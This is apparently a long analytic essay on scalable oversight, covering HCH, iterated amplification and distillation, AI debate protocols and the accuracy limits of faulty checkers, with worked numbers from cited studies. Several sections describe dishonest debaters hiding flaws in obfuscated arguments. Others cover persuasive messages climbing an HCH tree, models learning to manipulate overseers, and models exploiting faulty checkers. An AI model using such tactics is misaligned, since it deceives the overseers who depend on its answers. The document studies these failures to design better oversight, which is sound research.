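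Collman is right that 4 does not follow. People often recognise a good question when somebody suggests it, even if they would never have thought of it. Many teams working separately can therefore produce a longer list than one team.

They can even estimate how many questions are missing without knowing what they are, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 questions and another lists 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's questions. If it also found 60 per cent of all the questions, its 30 questions imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

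But the estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every question is about equally easy to think of. A question that people with the teams' training never think of would be missing from both lists and from the estimate. Wentworth's argument therefore still holds for shared blind spots, which also limit what a majority vote can achieve.

Wentworth pointed out that the argument applies equally to anybody's private reasoning, so he made an exception for a faithful simulation of people reflecting for a very long time, which would do as well as those people would have done. The argument therefore does not show that HCH is worse than unaided thought. But showing that HCH is better requires evidence other than watching it work, such as tests on questions with known answers.

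### When persuasive messages win

In 2022 Wentworth described a further danger that grows with the size of the tree. Suppose a copy near the bottom ignores the question and replies with a compelling argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The copy above is convinced and passes the message on. In a huge tree many such messages compete, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if everybody in the tree means well.

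A simple model shows when to expect it. Each person asks two subquestions, one in a thousand of the copies at the bottom sends up such a message, and anyone who receives it repeats it with a fixed probability. The person at the top then repeats it this often:

| Chance that a recipient repeats the message | Ten levels | Twenty levels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 29% | 99% |

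While the messages are rare, each level multiplies their frequency by twice the chance of repetition, so they die out if that chance is below one half and spread if it is above. With ten subquestions the threshold falls to one tenth, since each person hears from more copies. Redundancy can therefore do harm. If ten copies work on the same subquestion, a persuasive message can start in any of them, so a person who reads every reply is more exposed to it. A person who accepts only the majority's answer is better protected, because the other copies outvote a single copy that produces such a message.

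Collman suspected that HCH is vulnerable mainly because it has so little contact with experiment. He asked whether the danger would remain if the people worked in a laboratory and could test a good share of the subquestions. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic with experiments, although background knowledge already contains far more evidence than any experiment. But he expected people to avoid tests they thought would refute their answers, or to blame a failed prediction on another branch of the tree. Answers that people defend this way would also spread more easily.

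In the model, an experiment helps if it lowers the chance that people repeat a false message. A laboratory could test a false claim about salt and sugar in an afternoon, but not one about what passengers will want in ten years. False claims that are hard to test then have an advantage over easily tested ones, so partial testing may change which false claims reach the top more than how many do.

Wentworth did not think that persuasive messages would cripple a society of his own copies, because the copies would watch for such messages. He distrusted this intuition, since most people would probably think the same of their own copies and most would probably be wrong.

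### A flaw that neither debater can find

An overseer who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge one bad step in it if somebody points it out. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is built on this idea. Two models argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks the one that is wrong, and they continue with that one until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge only has to read a single path down the tree of claims.

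In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people tried debate on physics problems. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater who did not know which way the debate had gone. But they had no remedy for what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can find.

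A quick arithmetical test proves that 8,051 is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because no number from 2 to 45 divides it and neither does any number from 46 to 89. (A number that is not prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90.) The opponent knows that one of these two claims is false, but has to find the divisor to say which. For 8,051 this takes a few minutes of arithmetic and turns up 83. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The quick test works there too, but nobody knows how to find a factor. If the debaters keep splitting the range and choosing a part at random, they will almost certainly end on a true statement, and the dishonest debater wins.

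They did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the dishonest argument looks unlike an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater repeatedly adds related claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will include at least one false claim 1,023 times out of 1,024. The debater may not know which claims are false, but can still use them to support the wrong answer.

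The judge then sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says has a flaw somewhere. The judge will find every step right in an honest argument and nearly every step right in a dishonest one. Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two, and less than half of each already had about thirty claims. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest claims, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

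The number of checks a judge needs depends on how many flaws it takes to ruin the argument. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a single flaw is enough to ruin it. If there is only one, a judge who picks steps at random has to check 9,500 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 2,000 steps are wrong, 14 checks are enough for the same chance of finding a flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for random checks to find a flaw.

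They called this a quantitative limitation of both debate and IDA, so they saw it as a cost limit. But an argument can be too long for anyone ever to check, and they believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. An expert may justifiably be 90 per cent sure of an answer yet be unable to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This partly supports Wentworth, whose overseer is the layperson.

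### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making one debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent names one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find a wrong step by checking every step, which a model can do much faster than a person.

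"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that for an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater must do work proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

In that version, people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows human answers to vary at random. The work it requires depends on *K*, a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to such variation. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than *K*δ. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², and the debaters' work with *K*²*T* log *T*. The judge saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, but for some arguments *K* is as large as *T*.

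In one hypothetical example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would find a flaw in the study's method. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study alone, and the model wins if about three quarters of them find a flaw.

A fixed number of judgments can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million human answers on the disputed step to estimate a probability to within 1/600. A proof like this does not have to use the smallest number that would work, but even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers for that precision.

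The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that careful people with enough time could have checked the whole argument correctly. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors do not settle what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps. Their protocol therefore reduces the work of checking for an overseer who can recognise a bad step, but it does not help one who mistakes fake expertise for real expertise.

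Sometimes no debater could write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short for a model but far too long to produce in steps that a person can judge. The debaters then have to break the argument down piece by piece during the debate, and the argument can again contain flaws that are hard to find.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the debaters break the argument down piece by piece, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and claims that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. She gains only if she is right about the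 direction, and only as much as Bob's estimate was off.

Suppose one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by at most one point.

The theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every part herself and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is about 4. If the conclusion requires all *n* parts to be true, ρ is *n*. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob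 who keeps her average winnings low, even if her argument is unstable.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Each debate needs only one human judgment, at the very end, but Bob's computation may have to grow in proportion to *b*2^(3*b*), where *b* is the number of parts. The factor 2^(3*b*) is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The winnings also shrink with each level, so Bob has to estimate more precisely in a deeper debate. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, this multiplies his work by about another four million. These are upper bounds from a proof, and trained models might need far less computation, but the bounds themselves far exceed the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought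 almost hopeless.

The protocol also rejects true conclusions if nobody can find a stable argument for them, because it has no way to distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. Collman expected a cautious HCH to make the same kind of mistake.

### The least that a judge can pay

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to the parts. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues on that part.

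Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of 99 published papers support a conclusion, when most do not. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of the papers, which is a quarter of those she says are in favour. If Bob picks one of these at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim, even though he doesn't know which claims are false. Alice then has to defend that claim by dividing it into smaller ones. After *d* levels, Bob catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, and they can repeat the debate until the chance of missing a lie is small.

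Each run takes one human judgment. For an argument with five levels, the judge needs about this many:

| How the conclusion depends on its parts | ρ | Judgments for a 95% chance of catching a false answer | Judgments to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 parts support it, and it needs a majority | 4 | 3,100 | 9.5 billion |
| It needs all ten parts | 10 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 of 99 parts support it, and it needs a majority | 50 | 940 million | 9.5 billion |

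Random checks take far less work than reading everything when the evidence is redundant, but more when the conclusion depends on every part, as it does in a mathematical proof.

The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question, not only on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may need a strategy designed for a particular dishonest Alice to beat her, and such strategies are harder to learn through training.

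Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. Such a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* judgments to be right 95 per cent of the time on an argument whose levels all have sensitivity ρ. For a delicate argument with many levels, a better debate format won't avoid the need for so many judgments, and the developer has to find a sturdier way of dividing the question.

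*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) has a result that looks much more favourable. It shows that a judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is to compute. But this counts only the judge's queries. The numbers in the table are much larger because they allow for a Bob who cannot find the flaw himself.

Other researchers have tried to remove the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give protocols with a single prover for computations that consult human judgment. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the human answers, or if human judgment has a particular algebraic structure. Nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) includes a proof-of-concept experiment on images, but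 the checker could have estimated the answer without a prover by sampling about as many views of the image as it queried.

These results all concern whether the overseer reaches the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who argue honestly about the question may still disclose, through the transcript, information they should not.

### How a faulty checker limits accuracy

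Developers usually rely on something simpler than debate. They generate many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass, and suppose that every right attempt passes. An accepted answer is then right with probability

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

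Here is the accuracy of accepted answers with a checker that passes 5 per cent of wrong ones, and with two such checkers that make independent mistakes:

| Share of attempts that are right | One checker | Two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

If one attempt in a hundred is right and the overseer needs 90 per cent accuracy, a checker that accepts every right answer can accept only about one wrong answer in 900. If each checker accepts about one wrong answer in 20, the overseer needs three checkers whose mistakes are independent. The developer then faces a cost limit, because adding checkers raises accuracy. If all the checkers accept the same wrong answers, adding more leaves accuracy at 17 per cent, and the developer faces a capability limit.

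Wentworth's overseer fits the same formula. If the overseer accepts fakery as often as good work, *f* is 1 and the accepted answers are no better than a random choice. They are worse if it accepts bad answers more often than good ones. For example, if 30 per cent of the answers are good, and the overseer accepts half of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones, only 21 per cent of the accepted answers are good.

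At the other extreme, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs never accepts a wrong one. If it rejects some correct proofs, the developer only has to generate more attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls such checkers the exception. Most tasks have none, and even a set of software tests can pass an incorrect program.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on two collections of short programming tasks. They used each collection's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which programs worked. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

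They also asked how many attempts a developer should let a model make if a wrong program does harm. Even when computing was free, the best number was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because the harm from wrong programs outweighed the benefit of right ones. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so a developer would do better to spend the money on tests than on attempts.

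The models in that study are old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three collections of programming tasks. A weak helper therefore gets fewer attempts right, and more of its wrong ones pass.

Hard questions have a similar effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an answer which passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false pass. If a checker passes 1 per cent of wrong answers, about 1 per cent of passes are false when half of all attempts at a question pass, 9 per cent when one in ten passes, and about half when one in fifty passes. In the paper's measurements, the rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts a question needed, and the language models used as judges underestimated that rate.

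An overseer who asks for more attempts when a question is hard will therefore get the least reliable answers on the hardest questions. In recursive amplification, the next model trains on those answers. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on feedback from a faulty checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of doing the task.

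## Checking what survives distillation

The estimate that being ten times as careful costs about ten times as much assumes that each model faithfully reproduces the answers it learned from. If the models are less faithful, the developer loses part of the care it pays for in every round.

A distilled model may get questions wrong that the overseer and the helpers got right together. These mistakes may then build up, because the next model learns from answers that contain them. A model may also reproduce careful answers to familiar questions without having learned to take care. Suppose the overseer always checks who would lose service before comparing two transit designs. If the training questions are about inland cities, where the design with more stations usually wins, a model can match most of the overseer's answers by counting stations. A model that has learned this shortcut will still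 count stations when asked about a city of islands, and may choose a design that leaves one island without service.

Testing the model on questions similar to its training questions detects only the copying mistakes. To detect the other losses, a developer has to track the error rate over many rounds and test the model on new kinds of questions.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that each answer depends on two subanswers and that distillation adds a new mistake to a fraction δ of answers in every round. A bad subanswer ruins the answer unless the overseer catches it, and the overseer misses a fraction *s* of them. If the model's error rate is now *e*, then after the next round it is

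1 − (1 − δ)(1 − *se*)².

Here is the error rate when δ is one in a thousand:

| Bad subanswers that the overseer misses | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 100% | 64% | nearly 100% |

While errors are rare, each round multiplies the existing error rate by about 2*s* and adds δ. If the overseer misses a quarter of the bad subanswers, the old errors halve each round and the error rate settles at 2δ. If the overseer misses 60 per cent, the old errors grow by a fifth each round. A ten-round trial would then show an error rate of 2.5 per cent, which many developers would accept. If each answer needed ten subanswers instead of two, the overseer would have to catch nine out of ten bad subanswers to stop the growth.

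More training examples usually make a copy more accurate, so a developer can spend money to reduce δ. When the overseer misses a quarter of the bad subanswers, halving δ also halves the final error rate, and the developer faces a cost limit. If it misses 60 per cent, halving δ delays the same collapse by about four rounds, which is a capability limit for a scheme that needs a hundred. Asking more copies of the same model helps little, because every copy has learned the same mistakes.

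*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, treats the quality of distillation as an empirical question and notes that small errors may enter at that step. It compares the repeated rounds to a random walk. After a hundred independent steps, a walker is typically only ten steps from the start because the steps partly cancel, but a hundred steps in the same direction take the walker a hundred steps away. The critique also gives a reason to expect errors to favor one direction. An overseer who stops as soon as one helper produces an acceptable plan trains the next model to produce acceptable plans quickly, and after a few more rounds the models may be extremely good at manipulating the overseer. Wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts push the models in the same direction.

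### The 2018 experiments

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues could measure these losses because every question had a known answer. Besides repeated shuffles, the model X had to learn four other tasks:

- working out a variable's value from 64 definitions that refer to one another
- finding the distance between two points in a network of one-way links
- finding the label on the tree that contains a given point
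- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern

H, the hand-written program that divided the questions, looked up basic facts, such as whether a link joins two points, and always got the right answer.

X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Half the computation went on producing answers and half on learning from them, so by the earlier formula tenfold caution would have multiplied total computation by 5.5. Learning to divide a question was much easier than learning to answer it, so amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of H at work, depending on the task, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

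X was always less accurate than H and X working together, as expected of a copy. H and X together were slightly less accurate at one depth than X alone was on questions one level easier, because each answer needed several correct subanswers. These losses stayed small over the five depths of the shuffling task, but five depths are too few to show what would happen over a hundred.

The set-up also gave later steps several chances to remove errors. The system made the questions harder only after X matched at least 85 per cent of its training answers. H returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent. To find the first step of a route, H considered two suggestions, discarded any that was not a neighbour of the starting point, and kept the better one if both passed. Very few real questions have subanswers this easy to check.

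The experiments did not test whether a model can learn messy decompositions from people. OpenAI said at the time that involving people would introduce complications and that it planned to involve them later. An ordinary program could also solve all five tasks, and X always learned by copying answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead require learning a reward from the amplified overseer's judgments and training X to maximise it.

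They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask appeared reasonably often among them. X therefore never had to answer a kind of question it had not been trained on, so the experiments could not detect a model that answers carefully only when the question is familiar. In a realistic application, the designer would have to anticipate every subquestion people might ask.

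### AlphaGo Zero and the outside score

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, had already become superhuman by learning in a similar way. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes the parallel. The program learns to suggest promising moves quickly and to predict who will win. Before each move, it uses both abilities in a 1,600-step search, which finds a better move than the quick suggestion. It then trains its quick suggestions to match the search results. Better suggestions make the next search stronger, so it always has more to learn. In recursive amplification, the overseer's work with many copies of a model takes the place of the search.

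Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go give every search a definite loss function, which scores the result by who wins, and that the overseer has no equivalent. He imagined a Go-playing network that feeds its state back into itself and chooses somewhat better moves when it runs longer. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps. They let the second network run on from there, train another to jump to the new state, and repeat.

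If the original network stops improving after 300 steps, later rounds only reach the same standard faster, even if every copy is perfect. The process has no outside check on whether the network is getting better at Go, because it relies only on the network's own evaluations. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified could become very smart by running for long enough. Christiano accepted this and expected that people could.

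Charlie Steiner raised a similar point in the comments on paulfchristiano's post. He said that somebody eventually wins each game AlphaGo Zero plays, which keeps its predictions tied to reality. paulfchristiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter asked whether the overseer is grounded too, since the chain of questions eventually reaches somebody who answers without help. Steiner accepted that this helps when engineers collect training data. But a simulated game has a winner even if both players move at random, while a simulated discussion between bad advisers may not reach a true conclusion.

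In the 2018 experiments, X kept improving without an outside score, which answers part of the objection. But its teacher was a program whose decompositions were correct, so more rounds were bound to help if the copying was good enough. Yudkowsky's network stops improving because its own method reaches a limit, and the experiments did not test whether people's methods would too.

### Whether the copy has to be exact

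Yudkowsky also found imitation appealing because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have only the properties that the person has. Rewarding a model for results does not rule out extra properties. Engineers can verify that a program solves Rubik's cubes, for instance, but it is much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

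He thought exact imitation would often take more ability than the task itself. Building a program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, but they need paper and pencil to imitate one. A model that could imitate a person exactly would need all the person's abilities as well as its own. Such a model would already be dangerous, and the scheme could not start without it.

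A less exact copy could be less powerful, but then its safety depends on how it differs from the original. If it behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky would consider the guarantee pretty good. If the only guarantee were that people could not tell the copy from a person, it might differ in any way they cannot detect. In later rounds the models imitate teams of earlier imitations, so Yudkowsky wanted reason to believe that good intentions survive this second copying too.

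Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan did not rely on it. A smarter overseer with insight into the model's internal workings would look for harmful side effects, and other techniques would identify situations where the model was likely to behave badly. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", but he wanted a copy to be able to be much less capable than the original without acquiring harmful aims. He thought both kinds of check were hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if somebody showed him that either was impossible.

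His answer makes distillation depend on more than comparing answers, and the extra checks also cost money. Ofer, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, estimated how much longer a developer would need to build a highly capable system with safe distillation than without any restriction. He gave a 5 per cent chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30 per cent for at most ten times, and 60 per cent for at most a hundred times. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that the slowdown would probably be more than tenfold, and Christiano already thought a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless.

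### Stronger helpers, and students that fall behind

Distillation also makes the scheme more capable. An overseer can ask only a limited number of questions a day, but the helpers that answer them get stronger each round. This is why X could handle twice as many shuffles after each round while H asked roughly the same number of subquestions.

Some of the gain survives as long as distillation loses less than amplification adds. In Shah's illustration, the overseer's help added four levels and distillation removed one. If distillation removed all four, the scheme would make no progress.

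Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that the loss may grow as the teacher improves. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student models to match the predictions of teacher models, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. How well a student predicted text depended on its size, its amount of training and how well its teacher predicted text. The teacher's size made no further difference.

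Some students did better than their teachers. But improving the teacher helped a given student only up to a point, after which a better teacher produced a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what the teacher and the student can learn. In recursive amplification the teacher is supposed to improve every round, so a developer who keeps the model the same size might run into this gap. A larger model would help, but each round would then cost more than the last. The shortfall is therefore a capability limit for any model of fixed size, but a cost limit if the developer can keep paying for larger models.

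They also found that with enough data or computation, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. This matters less here because ordinary training requires good data to train on directly, and the scheme is for tasks that have none. Their results also cover only one round of copying and measure an average over ordinary web text. A student could come very close to its teacher on that average and still leave out a rare but important warning.

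### Models that train on their own answers

Other experiments repeat the copying many times. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on correct answers to short problems. The model then answered slightly longer problems, and the researchers added its answers to the training data and trained it again. The method relies on the model being able to go a little beyond what it has practised, without anyone dividing the problems into parts.

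The model started with strings of up to 10 digits and, after about a hundred rounds, could copy and reverse strings of more than 120 digits. When numbers were written backwards, it also went from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit ones almost perfectly, gaining one digit per round. If each of those 84 rounds had permanently spoiled 1 per cent of the answers that were still correct, 57 per cent would have been wrong by the end. New errors must therefore have been much rarer, or later training must have removed them. The original correct examples stayed in the training data, which may have helped.

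The same method failed on multiplication and mazes because errors accumulated. Progress resumed when the researchers discarded answers based on their length or kept only those that won a majority vote. They also found that the problems had to get harder gradually.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined amplification with distillation over repeated rounds. They had a model answer the parts of a problem, joined the answers by a rule, and trained the model to solve the whole problem in one step. The researchers divided the problems themselves and, in most tasks, supplied a simple rule for joining the parts. In one task, the model learned routes through grids of up to 13 connected rooms over twelve rounds. A model that started with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9 per cent on 2 to 13 rooms at the end, while one that started at 79.9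 per cent averaged 19.4 per cent.

A rough calculation separates the errors these models started with from those added in training. If each starting model had planned every room separately, with independent errors, joining its routes would have given an average accuracy of about 96 per cent for the stronger model and 25 per cent for the weaker one. Most of the weaker model's failures therefore come from errors it started with. The stronger model's rounds of training seem to have lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but they produced a model that plans the whole route at once.

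In an addition task, the rule added separate blocks of digits and joined the sums. For 1160 + 2245 it gave 33105, because it joined 11 + 22 = 33 to 60 + 45 = 105 instead of carrying the extra digit into the next block. The model improved at first, then got worse as it learned from such answers. When the researchers rejected every sum with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving for all eight rounds. It could even solve sums with such carries, perhaps because it had practised carrying inside the blocks.

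| Task | Check on the model's own answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copying strings (Lee and colleagues) | None | Still improving after about 100 rounds |
| Multiplication and mazes (Lee and colleagues) | None | Failed as errors accumulated |
| Room routes, weak start (Shin and colleagues) | None | Levelled off early in 12 rounds |
| Addition in blocks (Shin and colleagues) | None | Improved, then got worse within 8 rounds |
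| Addition in blocks (Shin and colleagues) | Rejected carries between blocks | Improved for all 8 rounds |

The training answers need not be perfect. On questions that require two to four linked facts, only 45 to 65 per cent of the joined answers were right in the first round, depending on model size, yet all three models improved over three rounds. Joined answers are more accurate than the model's direct ones whenever the errors in the parts and in the joining rule add up to less than the model's error rate on the whole question. But the proof in the paper shows only that, with enough examples, the new model's error rate is at most about twice the share of wrong answers it learned from, so the error rate could double in every round without exceeding that limit.

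Shin and colleagues also provide the closest evidence on whether good practice carries over to unfamiliar questions. They taught a model 119 text-processing commands, then trained it for three rounds to combine commands into longer programs. Thirty of the commands never appeared in these longer training programs, although the model kept practising them separately. On programs of two to six commands, accuracy was 88 per cent when all the commands had appeared in the longer training programs, 73 per cent when one had not, and 46 per cent when none had.

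The model knew every command and had learned to combine commands, but it often failed to combine the ones it had only practised individually. Although the experiment measured skill rather than caution, an overseer's habit of checking who loses their service could fail to transfer in the same way if the model has seen that habit applied only to inland cities.

More rounds will not always close such gaps. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule took the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, so no training answer could include a longer run that crossed the middle. When the run across the middle was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, the model almost never answered correctly. Discarding the wrong training answers made no difference, because no correct examples of such runs replaced them.

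### When a majority vote becomes the training signal

A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can train a model on its own most common answer to each question. If a question has two possible answers and the model learns in each round to answer as a majority of three attempts would, five rounds will reduce a 40 per cent error rate on that question to 3 per cent, but raise a 60 per cent error rate to 97 per cent.

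The overall result therefore depends on the mixture of questions. If four in five are of the easier kind, accuracy rises from 56 to 78 per cent. If only one in five is, accuracy falls from 44 to 22 per cent. The model becomes much more consistent in both cases, so a developer who measured only how often its attempts agreed with each other would see steady improvement even when accuracy was falling.

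Experiments have produced both results. In *Better, Faster* (2026), majority answers worked slightly less well than correct ones but still gave an average gain of 6.14 per cent across several models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for a small model whose majority answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition were nearly all wrong. During training, its attempts came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. This kind of training adjusts the model continuously, so the collapse can't naturally be measured in rounds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and recursive amplification moves toward harder questions.

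Some remedies don't require known correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when a clear majority of attempts support it, and *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions on which the attempts disagree. Both should help when the model is unsure, but neither rule by itself would reject a wrong answer that nearly every attempt supports. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) finds that repeated selection also narrows the range of answers the model produces, which makes other correct solutions harder to recover. An overseer in a later round would then have fewer disagreements to learn from.

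In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), adding correct answers for questions that the majority got wrong greatly reduced the collapse. The most effective method used the correct answers to choose which questions to fix. A developer who lacks those answers would need another way to find the majority's mistakes, which again requires an overseer who can recognise good work.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts as amplification

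Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many long attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model can then quickly solve problems that used to take it a long time, which lets it solve harder problems in its next long attempts.

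This is amplification under a broad definition, which covers any method that uses a slow procedure to make a model more capable and then trains the model to do the same thing faster. That definition also includes AlphaGo Zero, and one researcher complained that it was not obvious what it would exclude. In 2018, OpenAI drew the line more narrowly, saying that iterated amplification builds a training signal from scratch, whereas AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces one that already exists.

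The narrower definition is more useful for judging what limits the scheme. A program that checks answers can remove errors in every round, and each check adds information that the model did not have. An overseer who only combines earlier models' replies gets no such correction. Reinforcement learning's success is therefore good evidence that a model can keep learning from its own attempts when something outside it corrects them, but only weak evidence about what happens without that correction.

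A developer who has a reliable checker would use it even if amplification worked well. Developers' reliance on checkable answers therefore does not show that models reason too poorly to improve by amplification alone, though some people draw that lesson.

The two methods can also work together. Shin and colleagues gave a model chains of five operations on a string. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct solution, so there was nothing to reward. After a short period of training on joined answers, only 77 per cent of which were correct, the model solved some of the chains, and reinforcement learning then improved it steadily. On short Python programs, where reinforcement learning could already make progress, a model prepared this way reached 55.6 per cent accuracy with half the computation that reinforcement learning alone needed to reach 54.3 per cent. A developer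 could use amplification to get a model started on any task that has a checker, then use the checker to remove the mistakes that distillation leaves behind. This would not work for the transit authority, because it would have to wait ten years to check an answer.

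## Running a test that separates the two limits

The transit authority can't wait ten years to score an answer, but it can test the scheme on networks that cities built long ago. Researchers who know how those networks performed can hide the results from the scheme and score its answers against them. They need known results because watching the scheme work doesn't reveal the questions that nobody in it thought to ask.

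### Setting up the test

1. Choose several hundred tasks with known answers. Hide the answers from everyone who works on the tasks, including the person at the top.
2. Decide what success rate the task requires and how long each worker may think. The result applies only to that length of time.
3. Run the scheme at a series of budgets, each several times the last, with the same overseer throughout. Spend the extra on more copies, more checks and more levels, in whatever mixture did best in pilot runs. If the extra money buys only copies, a plateau may just mean that copies were the wrong thing to buy.
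4. Plot success against budget. Steady gains suggest a cost limit.
5. If the curve flattens below the required level, repeat the series with one ingredient replaced. An expert can divide the questions, a perfect checker can judge the answers, or the overseer and helpers can answer directly instead of the model trained to copy them. If the plateau lifts, the ingredient that the researchers replaced was holding the scheme back.

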